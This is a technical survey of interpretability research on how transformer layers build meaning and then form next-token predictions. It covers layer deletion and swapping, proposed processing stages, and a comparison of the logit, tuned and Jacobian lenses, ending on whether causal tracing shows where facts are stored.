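A circuit explains one kind of prediction, and its steps can occur at different depths in different models. When researchers average over many predictions, they find that lower layers mostly build a representation of the text's meaning, and upper layers mostly convert it into a next-token prediction. If this pattern is general, we could tell roughly where a typical prediction forms without tracing its circuit.

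### Removing and swapping layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models predict the next token when a layer is deleted or two neighbouring layers are swapped. The tests used four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. When a layer was deleted, the residual stream passed through that level unchanged. In a swap, the model ran layer 11 before layer 10, for example. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, which suggests that not every layer depends closely on the one before it.

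The first and last layers were much more sensitive. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

In the middle layers, swapping neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer, which suggests that the order of neighbouring layers often matters little. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B, Lad and colleagues also compared a layer's usual output with its output after a swap. In much of the lower half, when an MLP ran one step early, its output was closer to the usual output of the layer it had replaced than to its own usual output. From about halfway up, a moved MLP's output stayed much the same and had little in common with its neighbours' outputs. The upper MLPs therefore seem more specialised than the lower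 ones.

This tolerance is compatible with circuits whose steps have a fixed order, because a swap disrupts a circuit only if it reverses two steps that depend on each other. In GPT-2 small's two-name circuit, the induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, so swapping those two layers would leave the order of the steps intact. Csordás and colleagues point out that every earlier study of this kind found mathematics problems to be an exception to this tolerance, so the 72–95% figure probably doesn't apply to calculations with several steps.

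### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues extended their measurements to 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed that all of them process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines tokens into words and names | Deletion ruins predictions, and attention favours nearby tokens |
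| Feature engineering | Works out meaning from context | Classifiers read word meaning better, but the logit lens shows little progress |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote specific tokens appear, and the candidates narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unsuitable candidates | Neurons that suppress specific tokens appear, and MLP outputs grow |

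The first stage has the most direct evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, a head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used activation patching to study this process in twelve models. In layer 1, a few attention heads bring a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of the word, and the MLP combines it with that piece's own embedding. Most of the process happens in the first 6–30% of layers. Its depth depends on how the model encodes token positions, not on the model's size.

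For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The effect is modest, since accuracy stayed below 65% in the five models they plotted, compared with 50% for guessing.

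Over the same layers, the logit lens showed little sign of a prediction. Lad and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the lens's output, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and 1,024 equally likely tokens give 10 bits. Entropy stayed high until about the middle of the stack, then fell steadily. They concluded that the middle layers contain features of meaning that the model has not yet turned into a prediction.

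Deleting layers can't show where the first of the two middle stages ends and the second begins, because models tolerate deletions in both. The evidence for that boundary comes from the logit lens and a count of two types of neurons.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

The values of most MLP neurons give tokens static scores that are spread fairly evenly around zero. A prediction neuron scores a small set of tokens far above the rest, and a suppression neuron scores a small set far below. GPT-2 XL has neurons of both types for words ending in "-ing". To find both types of neuron automatically, Lad and colleagues looked for high kurtosis, which means that a few scores are extreme, and used the skew to tell whether those scores were high or low.

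In all 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around halfway through the layers and are most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. The more common of the two types peaks at roughly 3% of a layer's neurons in GPT-2, 10% in Pythia and 25% in Phi.

The method uses only the model's weights, so the choice of prompts can't have produced the pattern. But it relies on the unembedding, so it may miss neurons in the lower half for the same reason that the logit lens may miss predictions there. The labels are also less certain for Llama and Qwen because their gated neurons can have negative coefficients, which make a "prediction neuron" lower the logits of the tokens it would otherwise promote.

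Suppression near the end is consistent with the late MLP values that push the leading token down in GPT-2, and with the copy suppression by attention head 10.7. To test whether late layers narrow the prediction, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice. This lowered the entropy of the final output when the block was in the upper half of the model, and at 80–90% of depth it also improved benchmark scores. The upper layers evidently narrow the prediction, but repeating a layer runs all its parts twice, so the experiment can't show that suppression neurons are responsible. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found a similar last stage in models that make predictions from tables of data, where the entropy of the prediction kept changing after accuracy had levelled off.

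*Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), the published version of the study, renames the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the four stages as a hypothesis. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate. A single layer may contribute to several stages, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern, as the wide spread of settling depths in GPT-2 suggests.

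### A change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Part of this evidence is Lad and colleagues' finding that attention to the five preceding tokens declines with depth. Csordás and colleagues objected that the upper layers could be attending to more distant text or to more tokens, in which case those layers would still be gathering context. The researchers therefore directly measured each layer's effect on the residual stream and on later computation, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

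They began with the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream it receives:

relative contribution = |a(l) + m(l)| / |h(l−1)|

This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the layers, then dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers. One would expect a gradual fall instead, because the stream grows as layers add to it.

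They also measured the direction of each contribution by its cosine similarity to the stream, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. If the stream is (4, 0), adding (1, 0) gives a cosine of 1 and strengthens what is there, adding (−1, 0) gives −1 and partly erases it, and adding (0, 1) gives 0 and writes something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was mostly positive in the lowest layers, then mostly negative until the middle, where it abruptly turned positive again. The upper half therefore tends to strengthen what the stream already contains. The measure is crude, since adding (−1, 3) gives −0.32 and would count as erasing, although most of what it writes is new.

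The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the upper half changed them little. Since these upper layers still matter for the current prediction, they seem to adjust it largely independently of one another. This may be why models tolerate layer swaps so well.

The architecture partly explains why skipping upper layers at one token hardly affects the tokens after it. What layer 70 writes can reach later tokens only through attention in the few layers above it, and what the last layer writes can't reach them at all. But this alone would make the effect decline gradually with depth, and it dropped sharply near the middle of the network.

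The last signal was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the logit lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. For a final distribution p and a layer's distribution q, it is commonly defined as

KL = Σ p(w) · ln[p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over all tokens w. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the final probabilities of two tokens are 80% and 20% and a layer gives each 50%, it is 0.19. In Llama 3.1 70B, the divergence began to fall near the middle. From about the same point, the logit lens's top five tokens increasingly matched the model's final top five.

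Many signals change at the same depth, but most of this evidence comes from ten random problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. In the skipping experiments, the researchers recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems so that rarely used layers would count, but some of those layers may not be used in any of the ten problems. The division between context-building and output-forming layers also held on harder problems, which bears on whether difficulty affects depth.

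The 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 showed much the same pattern, and Qwen 3 8B and 14B showed a weaker one. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the lower layers mostly stored information without building on one another, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. The cosine still changed sign near the middle in every model. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), a follow-up on models of several sizes, found that the sign change stayed at nearly the same fraction of depth as models grew, while boundaries based on the KL divergence or the top five tokens moved slightly later.

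### When the answer reaches the final position

Skipping a layer shows that it matters, but not whether its work concerns the input or the answer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, separated the two by changing the input and the answer in the same prompts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to complete sentences such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from March is". Twelve intervals and twelve starting months give 144 prompts. Llama chose the right month in 95% of them, Mistral in 85% and Qwen in 70%, counting only the logits of the twelve months.

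To change the input, the researchers subtracted the average residual stream at "March" in a given layer from the average at "April" and added the difference at "March" in the prompt. If this works, the answer should move from "May" towards "June". To change the answer directly, they grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted. They then subtracted the average final-position state for "May" from the one for "June" and added the difference at the final position. They measured the effect as the change in the logit gap between the two months. If the logit for "June" was 3 below the logit for "May" before the intervention and 1 above it afterwards, the effect is 4.

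Changing the input worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the final position worked in roughly the last third. The input months and the answers come from the same set of words, which might have affected the result, so the researchers also changed the interval, for instance from "Two" to "Three". The pattern was the same, and it also appeared in tasks about days of the week and hours on a clock. They placed the boundary between the two groups of layers at the layer where changing the interval and changing the final position had the most similar effects in size. Its position varied by no more than 2.5% of the model's depth across the three tasks.

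Early changes at the final position fail because every prompt ends in "is". In the lowest layers, that position contains almost nothing about the months, so the averages for "May" and "June" prompts are nearly the same. Late changes at "March" fail because attention has already copied the relevant information. The boundary therefore shows when information about the answer has reached the final position, not that all the layers below process context and all those above form predictions.

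Haim and McNamee then changed only the direction of a state, keeping its length. Doing this in the upper layers at the final position still changed the answer, while changing only the length had almost no effect anywhere. This makes sense because the final normalisation rescales the vector, so its direction determines the logits. At the input tokens, changing only the direction was mostly ineffective.

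In Wikipedia text, the angle between two states reflected how different the model's predictions were in the upper layers but not the lower ones. This relationship appeared at about the depth where changes to the final position began to work. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the boundary isn't specific to calendar sums.

### Three phases in trained readouts

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used a readout meant to correct the logit lens's weakness in the lower layers. For each layer they trained a matrix A and a vector b to make

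W · Norm(h + Ah + b)

match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. They did this for eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

In the two largest models, this readout ranked the final token first about 20% of the time at layer 1, though elsewhere the paper gives 28–33% for that layer. After one layer, the stream still mostly represents the current token, and a trained matrix can learn that "States" often follows "United", so a high rate there needn't mean that the model has already formed its prediction. The later increase is more informative. The readout's accuracy rose to about 56% in the middle phase, while the logit lens's was still only 3–10%. The lack of progress that Lad and colleagues saw in the middle layers is therefore at least partly due to a limitation of the logit lens.

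Accuracy rose smoothly with no clear boundaries, so Lombardo and colleagues looked for phases in the matrices. They found the directions in the residual stream to which each layer's A responds most strongly, then compared them with those of the next layer. The similarity rose in the lower layers, levelled off in the middle and fell near the top. On average, these three phases took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth.

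In the first phase, layers add new directions to the residual stream, and several candidate tokens are present at once. In the second phase, one candidate gradually strengthens relative to the others. In the last phase, updates become up to ten times larger, MLP layers contribute more than attention, and the logit lens starts to decode the correct token 30–50% of the time. This phase resembles Lad and colleagues' final stages, in which MLP outputs also grow.

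The method for finding boundaries always returns one in the lower half of the layers and one in the upper half, so it could not have found a single change in the middle, like the one in Llama 3.1 70B. Simple curves with one peak fit the similarity scores well, which supports the choice of three phases. But the study changed nothing inside the models, so what each phase does remains an interpretation.

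### Why the boundaries differ

| Study | Signal | Models | Text | Boundary, as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inside the LLM Word Factory* | Patching of pieces of words | 12 models | English words | 6–30% |
| Lad and colleagues | Logit lens and neuron types | 16 models, up to 6.9B | Mixed text | About 50%, with another change in the last few layers |
| Csordás and colleagues | Contributions, skipped layers and logit lens | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly ten mathematics problems | About 50% |
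| Haim and McNamee | Changes to input and final position | Three models, 7B–8B | Calendar and clock sums | About 67% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Similarity of trained readouts | Eight models, 1B–32B | Mixed text | About 20% and 79% |

Some of these boundaries mark different events. Most word pieces have been combined by 30% of depth at the latest, which fits a first phase ending at about 20%. At the midpoint, the logit lens's output starts to approach the final prediction, whereas at 79% the stream starts to take the form that the unembedding requires. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports another range, 38–92% of depth, from the Jacobian lens, a readout based on each layer's average effect on later outputs.

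Two of the studies used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference between one-half and two-thirds. Csordás and colleagues replaced the state at one prompt token with an average state. In a simple arithmetic question, this affected the answer only up to about the middle layer. Haim and McNamee could still change the answer by intervening on the input tokens up to about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The studies used different tasks and different measures. Csordás and colleagues recorded changes in probability, which can hide a weak effect when the model is confident. If the logit gap between two candidates falls from 10 to 8, the leading token's probability only drops from 99.995% to 99.97%, but Haim and McNamee's measure would show a change of 2.

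The depth at which attention carries information to the final position varies with the task. In the experiments on factual recall, attention did this about two-thirds of the way up GPT-2 XL, but halfway up Pythia-2.8B when the task was to recall which sport an athlete plays.

Percentages may also be the wrong unit for some boundaries. Lombardo and colleagues found that as models got deeper, the middle phase grew while the last phase took up a nearly constant number of layers. A seven-layer final phase, for example, would be 25% of a 28-layer model but 11% of a 64-layer one. A change at the midpoint could still be at 50% in both.

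Csordás and colleagues got a somewhat different result when they trained linear maps from the states of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the 14B version. Each layer mapped best to the layer at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation evenly over more layers. They tested only one pair of models, and the match between layers was probably too rough to rule out a last phase with a fixed number of layers.

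## What vocabulary readouts of a layer can show

Several of these boundaries come from vocabulary readouts, so they depend on how a layer's top-ranked token is interpreted. That token may already be the model's prediction. But the layer may only contain information from which the token can be predicted, or the token may name a concept that the model uses for something other than its next word. The three main readouts, the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, often rank different tokens first at the same layer.

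### The logit lens and its assumption

The 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced the logit lens with readouts from the largest GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Many of the top tokens in earlier layers were wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", the top token was "million" in earlier layers and a comma at the end, though the text continued with "billion". The readouts typically went from nonsense in some of the lowest layers to words of the right type, and then to good candidates around the middle layers.

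In "interpreting GPT: the logit lens", vocabulary readouts of GPT-2's layers almost never showed the token that the model had just read. The post speculated that GPT-2 turns each token into a guess about the next one almost immediately and then refines that guess. After readers questioned the measure behind this idea, the post added plots of the input token's rank. That rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, so the layers had not discarded the input token completely.

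In another example, the text said that "plasma" sometimes means a state of matter, then began a second sentence about other times "when people say plasma". GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked low at the position making the prediction until the last few layers. It stayed unusually readable at the position of the first "plasma". The model evidently had the word available there all along, and an attention head presumably copied it to the predicting position in a late layer.

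The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. The post gave two reasons why this might roughly hold. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so keeping the same coordinates is easiest to learn, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a model doesn't have to keep the same coordinates. Suppose the unembedding maps (1, 0) to "red" and (0, 1) to "blue". If layer 10 stores "red" as (0, 1) and layer 11 then adds (1, −1), the logit lens at layer 10 ranks "blue" first even though the model predicts "red".

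*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens works poorly on several other models. In the paper's GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, a pattern the blog post had not found in GPT-2.

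They also found that the lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probability for each token over many texts and compared these averages with those of the model's final output. The KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The divergence between the averaged final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ greatly in size, was 0.0068 bits. A token can therefore rank first at a layer for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

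### A trained map for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by adding a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(l) = W · Norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

The matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector represents what the remaining layers add on average. In the red and blue example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the lens would correctly give "red".

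Training adjusts only A and b, to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. Belrose and colleagues used the model's output as the target, rather than the word that came next, so that training would not reward the map for learning more about language than the model had. Training takes 250 steps, and a full set of maps takes less than an hour on a server with eight GPUs.

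In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and much less of the constant bias towards certain tokens. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, which suggests that the coordinates change gradually from layer to layer.

A trained map can pick up patterns that the model never uses, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal checks. In the first, they searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's own states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. In the second, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with their values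 from another text. The lens's probabilities and the model's tended to shift in similar ways, more so in later layers, and they matched somewhat better than with the logit lens.

These checks are better evidence about which information the tuned lens uses than about when the model forms its prediction. Suppose a layer contains the facts that the question asks for a colour and that the text is about planets. A map trained on enough text could learn to predict "red" from those facts, even if the model only computes the answer ten layers later. The model also uses both facts, so removing either would change the outputs of both the model and the lens, and the lens would pass the checks. The same concern applies to the trained readouts of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. When a layer contains little information about the next token, a trained map does best by predicting a common word, which is probably why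 such words dominated the early readouts of Pythia-6.9B.

### Better answers in the middle layers

A layer's readout can give the right answer even when the model's final answer is different. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) showed this with prompts that contain misleading examples, applying the logit lens at every layer of 11 models on 14 datasets. The prompts asked the models to classify texts, for instance as positive or negative, after up to 40 worked examples. In one version the examples were labelled correctly, and in another the labels were consistently swapped, so that every positive text was labelled negative and vice versa.

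In the lower layers, accuracy was about the same with correct examples as with false ones. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, at nearly the same depth for every dataset. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. Above that point, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones.

The table shows average accuracy with false examples. To find out which components were responsible, the researchers also zeroed only the attention heads or only the MLPs in the late layers (those after layer 30 in GPT-2 XL, 16 in GPT-J and 32 in GPT-NeoX).

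| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

The effect is large in GPT-J and comes almost entirely from late attention. For GPT-NeoX, the differences are smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points, although stopping at the best layer for each dataset can help more than stopping at one fixed layer. With correct examples, removing GPT-J's late layers lowered its score by only 1.5 points.

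Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that resemble induction heads. When the model classifies "beet", such a head attends to the labels that followed other vegetables in the examples and copies them, even if those labels are "sport". Using only a toy dataset, the researchers picked the five strongest of these heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the model's heads. On that dataset, the five heads raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the true one. Removing them closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones, averaged over the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped.

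So the true label can be readable at layer 16 of GPT-J even when the model will answer with the false one. For these prompts, we would get a late depth if we defined formation as the first layer where the final answer ranks first, but an early one if we defined it as the first layer where the correct answer is available. The readout at layer 16 is still wrong more than half the time, so it would be too strong to conclude that the model "knows" the right answer there. The effect also seems to depend on the meaning of the label words. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the middle-layer readouts did no better than chance on false examples.

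Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens fails, and found a similar peak before the last layer, so the result doesn't depend on one readout. Halawi and colleagues argue that the logit lens is in one respect stronger evidence than a trained classifier. The logit lens succeeds only if the information lies along a direction that the model's own unembedding later uses, whereas a classifier can succeed on any information in the state. Information along such a direction is available to the output, but later layers can still overwrite it.

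### Averaging a layer's effect on later words

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, whereas the Jacobian lens measures what a layer's vector tends to cause. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and tested it mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in a function's input changes its output. Here the input is the residual stream h(l, t) at layer l and position t, and the output is the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over a thousand short texts:

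J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(l) = W · Norm(J(l) h(l))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Computing J requires no training, and in the researchers' tests on Sonnet 4.5, a lens computed from as few as ten texts outperformed the other two lenses.

The averaging removes effects specific to one context. Suppose a small step along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in half of a thousand texts and does nothing in the rest. In one text, a question about legs, the same step also raises the logit of "eight" by 3. The average effect is 0.5 for "spider" and 0.003 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider". Including later positions allows a concept to appear in the readout when the model might mention it at some point but not as the next word. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026)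 accordingly divides the readout into predictions for the next few tokens and predictions of a small number of concepts.

Each token also gets a vector in each layer, v = J(l)ᵀu, where u is the token's unembedding vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, to first order, v is the direction in which a small step raises the token's score most, averaged over contexts. These vectors make it possible to exchange one concept for another. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse, which gives the coordinates of a state along those two vectors:

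c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(c with its entries exchanged − c)

If the two vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the state is (3, 0.5, 2), the new state is (0.5, 3, 2). Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, this kind of swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

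Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, typically by about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the view that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". If the vector for "spider" had already contained some of the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

### From noise to concepts to the next token

Gurnee and colleagues found three bands of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Up to about 38% of the model's depth, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about 92%, they often show concepts that are neither the current token nor the next one, and the same concept tends to stay at the top over several neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readouts switch to the next token. Their accuracy at predicting it is near zero in most of the first band, rises slowly in the middle, and jumps at the end.

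In one example, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the readout changed through the layers from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then to "seven". It became "edly", the next piece of the word, only in the last layers. "Seven" was the top token over a range of layers, but it was never a candidate for the next token.

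Because the lens produced these bands, the boundary at 38% could be an artefact. Gurnee and colleagues tested it without the lens by replacing a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the mixture. In the lower layers, the state changed smoothly as they varied the proportions. From about 38%, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something does change in the model at that depth, but this experiment doesn't show whether the lower layers lack readable concepts or the lens fails to read them, and the researchers leave that question open. They also concede that they set the upper boundary after looking at the results.

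In arithmetic, changing an intermediate value altered the answer at about the same depth where that value became readable. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the larger Claude Opus 4.5 had 21 at the top of the readout at about 71% of depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers. The researchers then shifted the state from the average for one intermediate value towards the average for another, one layer at a time. Changing 21 redirected the answer at around 71% of depth, changing 42 at around 79%, and changing 49 only near the end.

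### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Often the words in a readout match less closely what the model uses to produce its output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's name for another in lens coordinates. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote in Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. "Spanish" was about equally readable in both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

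A vocabulary readout can also miss information that the model uses. The model can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break each line at about the right place, which requires some count of the characters. Yet no numbers appeared in the readouts during this task, and swapping the numbers in lens coordinates left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

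A token that appears in a layer's vocabulary readout can help the model avoid saying that token. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction between 38% and 54% of the model's depth hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the direction between 75% and 92% made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. So if "France" ranks first in the readout at 45% of depth, the model may be using it to avoid saying "France".

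### What the average leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most often on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions. The tuned lens did so least often, and recovered almost nothing where the next token was a full stop or a line break. But the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was generally the worst.

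The Jacobian lens was designed to find intermediate concepts, so comparing lenses on that task favours it, and its developers ran the tests themselves. The causal results are harder to dismiss. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses. The researchers also found that in the lowest third of the layers, the tuned lens differs from the logit lens almost only by its constant vector b. That vector is the same for every prompt, so the tuned lens's better predictions there don't come from a better reading of the prompt.

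The Jacobian lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it showed blackmail only as "black" and photosynthesis only as "phot". Some of its readouts make no sense to a human reader. A Jacobian also describes small changes, while the exchanges above are large. These exchanges often work, but in a test on 16 kinds of question they gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 cases. Nearly all exchanges between countries succeeded, but none between numbers did.

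Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, examined what survives the averaging. They point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian for any actual text, and in four open models its strongest effects did differ visibly from those of the individual matrices. They dispute Yan and colleagues' analysis because it assumes that a model's internal states follow a Gaussian distribution, which they do not. Their own theory splits the lens's response to a direction v, a vector of length 1, into three factors:

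|Jv| = a(v) × ρ₁(v) × ρ₂(v)

The first factor is the average size of the effect that a step along v has on the final states. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is, one across later token positions and the other across texts. If a step along one direction raises the logit of "yes" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average change is zero and the lens misses the direction. If a step along another direction raises the logit by 1 in every text, the effect is half as large in each text, but the average change is 1.

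Ostrow and colleagues confirmed that the lens's leading directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions in the four open models. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the theory predicted the order in which the lens ranked the hidden variables. The researchers fit the lens on only one dataset and used only one layer of each open model.

The Jacobian lens is therefore poor at detecting processing that depends heavily on context. If the effects of a low layer's directions vary widely from text to text, they will cancel in the average, and the readout will look like noise even if the layer is essential to the prediction. The theory also shows that a direction can matter in the lens's readout while explaining very little of the variation in a model's states. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the concepts in the readout account for at most 10%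 of that variation.

### One prompt through three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues applied all three lenses to a two-step question whose answer is "red", the colour of Mars. The table shows what each lens ranked first at increasingly deep layers.

| Lens | Top tokens, from lower to higher layers | Where "red" comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" up to 58% of depth, then "Mars", then "red" | Above 58% |
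| Tuned lens | "red" from 38% onward | 38% |
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | Same upper layers as the logit lens |

According to the tuned lens, the prediction has formed at 38% of depth, before either of the other lenses shows "Mars". The logit lens indicates that it forms in the upper layers, with no sign of progress before 58%. The Jacobian lens shows the answer at about the same depth as the logit lens does, but it also shows the model processing the question well before that.

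A causal test could help decide between these estimates. If exchanging "Mars" for another planet above 38% depth still changes the answer, the model had not yet fixed "red" when the tuned lens first gave it. Gurnee and colleagues don't report that test for this prompt, but their results on similar questions suggest that the exchange would change the answer and that 38% is too early. The model might also have a more direct route from the words of the question to "red", like the direct connections from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that case, some of the early support for "red" would be real, even though the final answer still depended on "Mars".

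## Whether causal effects show where facts are stored

Bringing the answer back by restoring a state doesn't show that the model stores the fact there, though claims about factual recall often assume it does. A model stores facts in its weights, which stay the same across prompts, and causal tracing replaces only the states the model computes with those weights for each prompt. The clean state at "le" after layer 15 contains everything that layers 0 to 15 wrote there, so its effect can't show which of them supplied "Seattle". Restoring only MLP outputs narrows down the possible sources, but those MLPs also received clean input from the layers below.

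If causal tracing finds the weights that store a fact, the layer it identifies should be the best place to edit that fact. ROME's success in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL seemed to confirm this, but that comparison averaged over many facts.

### Tracing and editing the same fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing with editing for each fact individually. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each by restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers together. For each layer, they recorded the largest share of the lost probability that was recovered at any token position. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, trying nine of the 28 layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved, so a rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.5.

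For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit in GPT-J, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

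These percentages are less dramatic than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the last layer's poor results, and there was little left for tracing to explain. But the result doesn't depend on ROME alone. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMIT and with restricted fine-tuning of one or five layers. They also tried different kinds of edit to see whether one would match tracing better. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

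| Kind of edit | Subject in the input | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Restore the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

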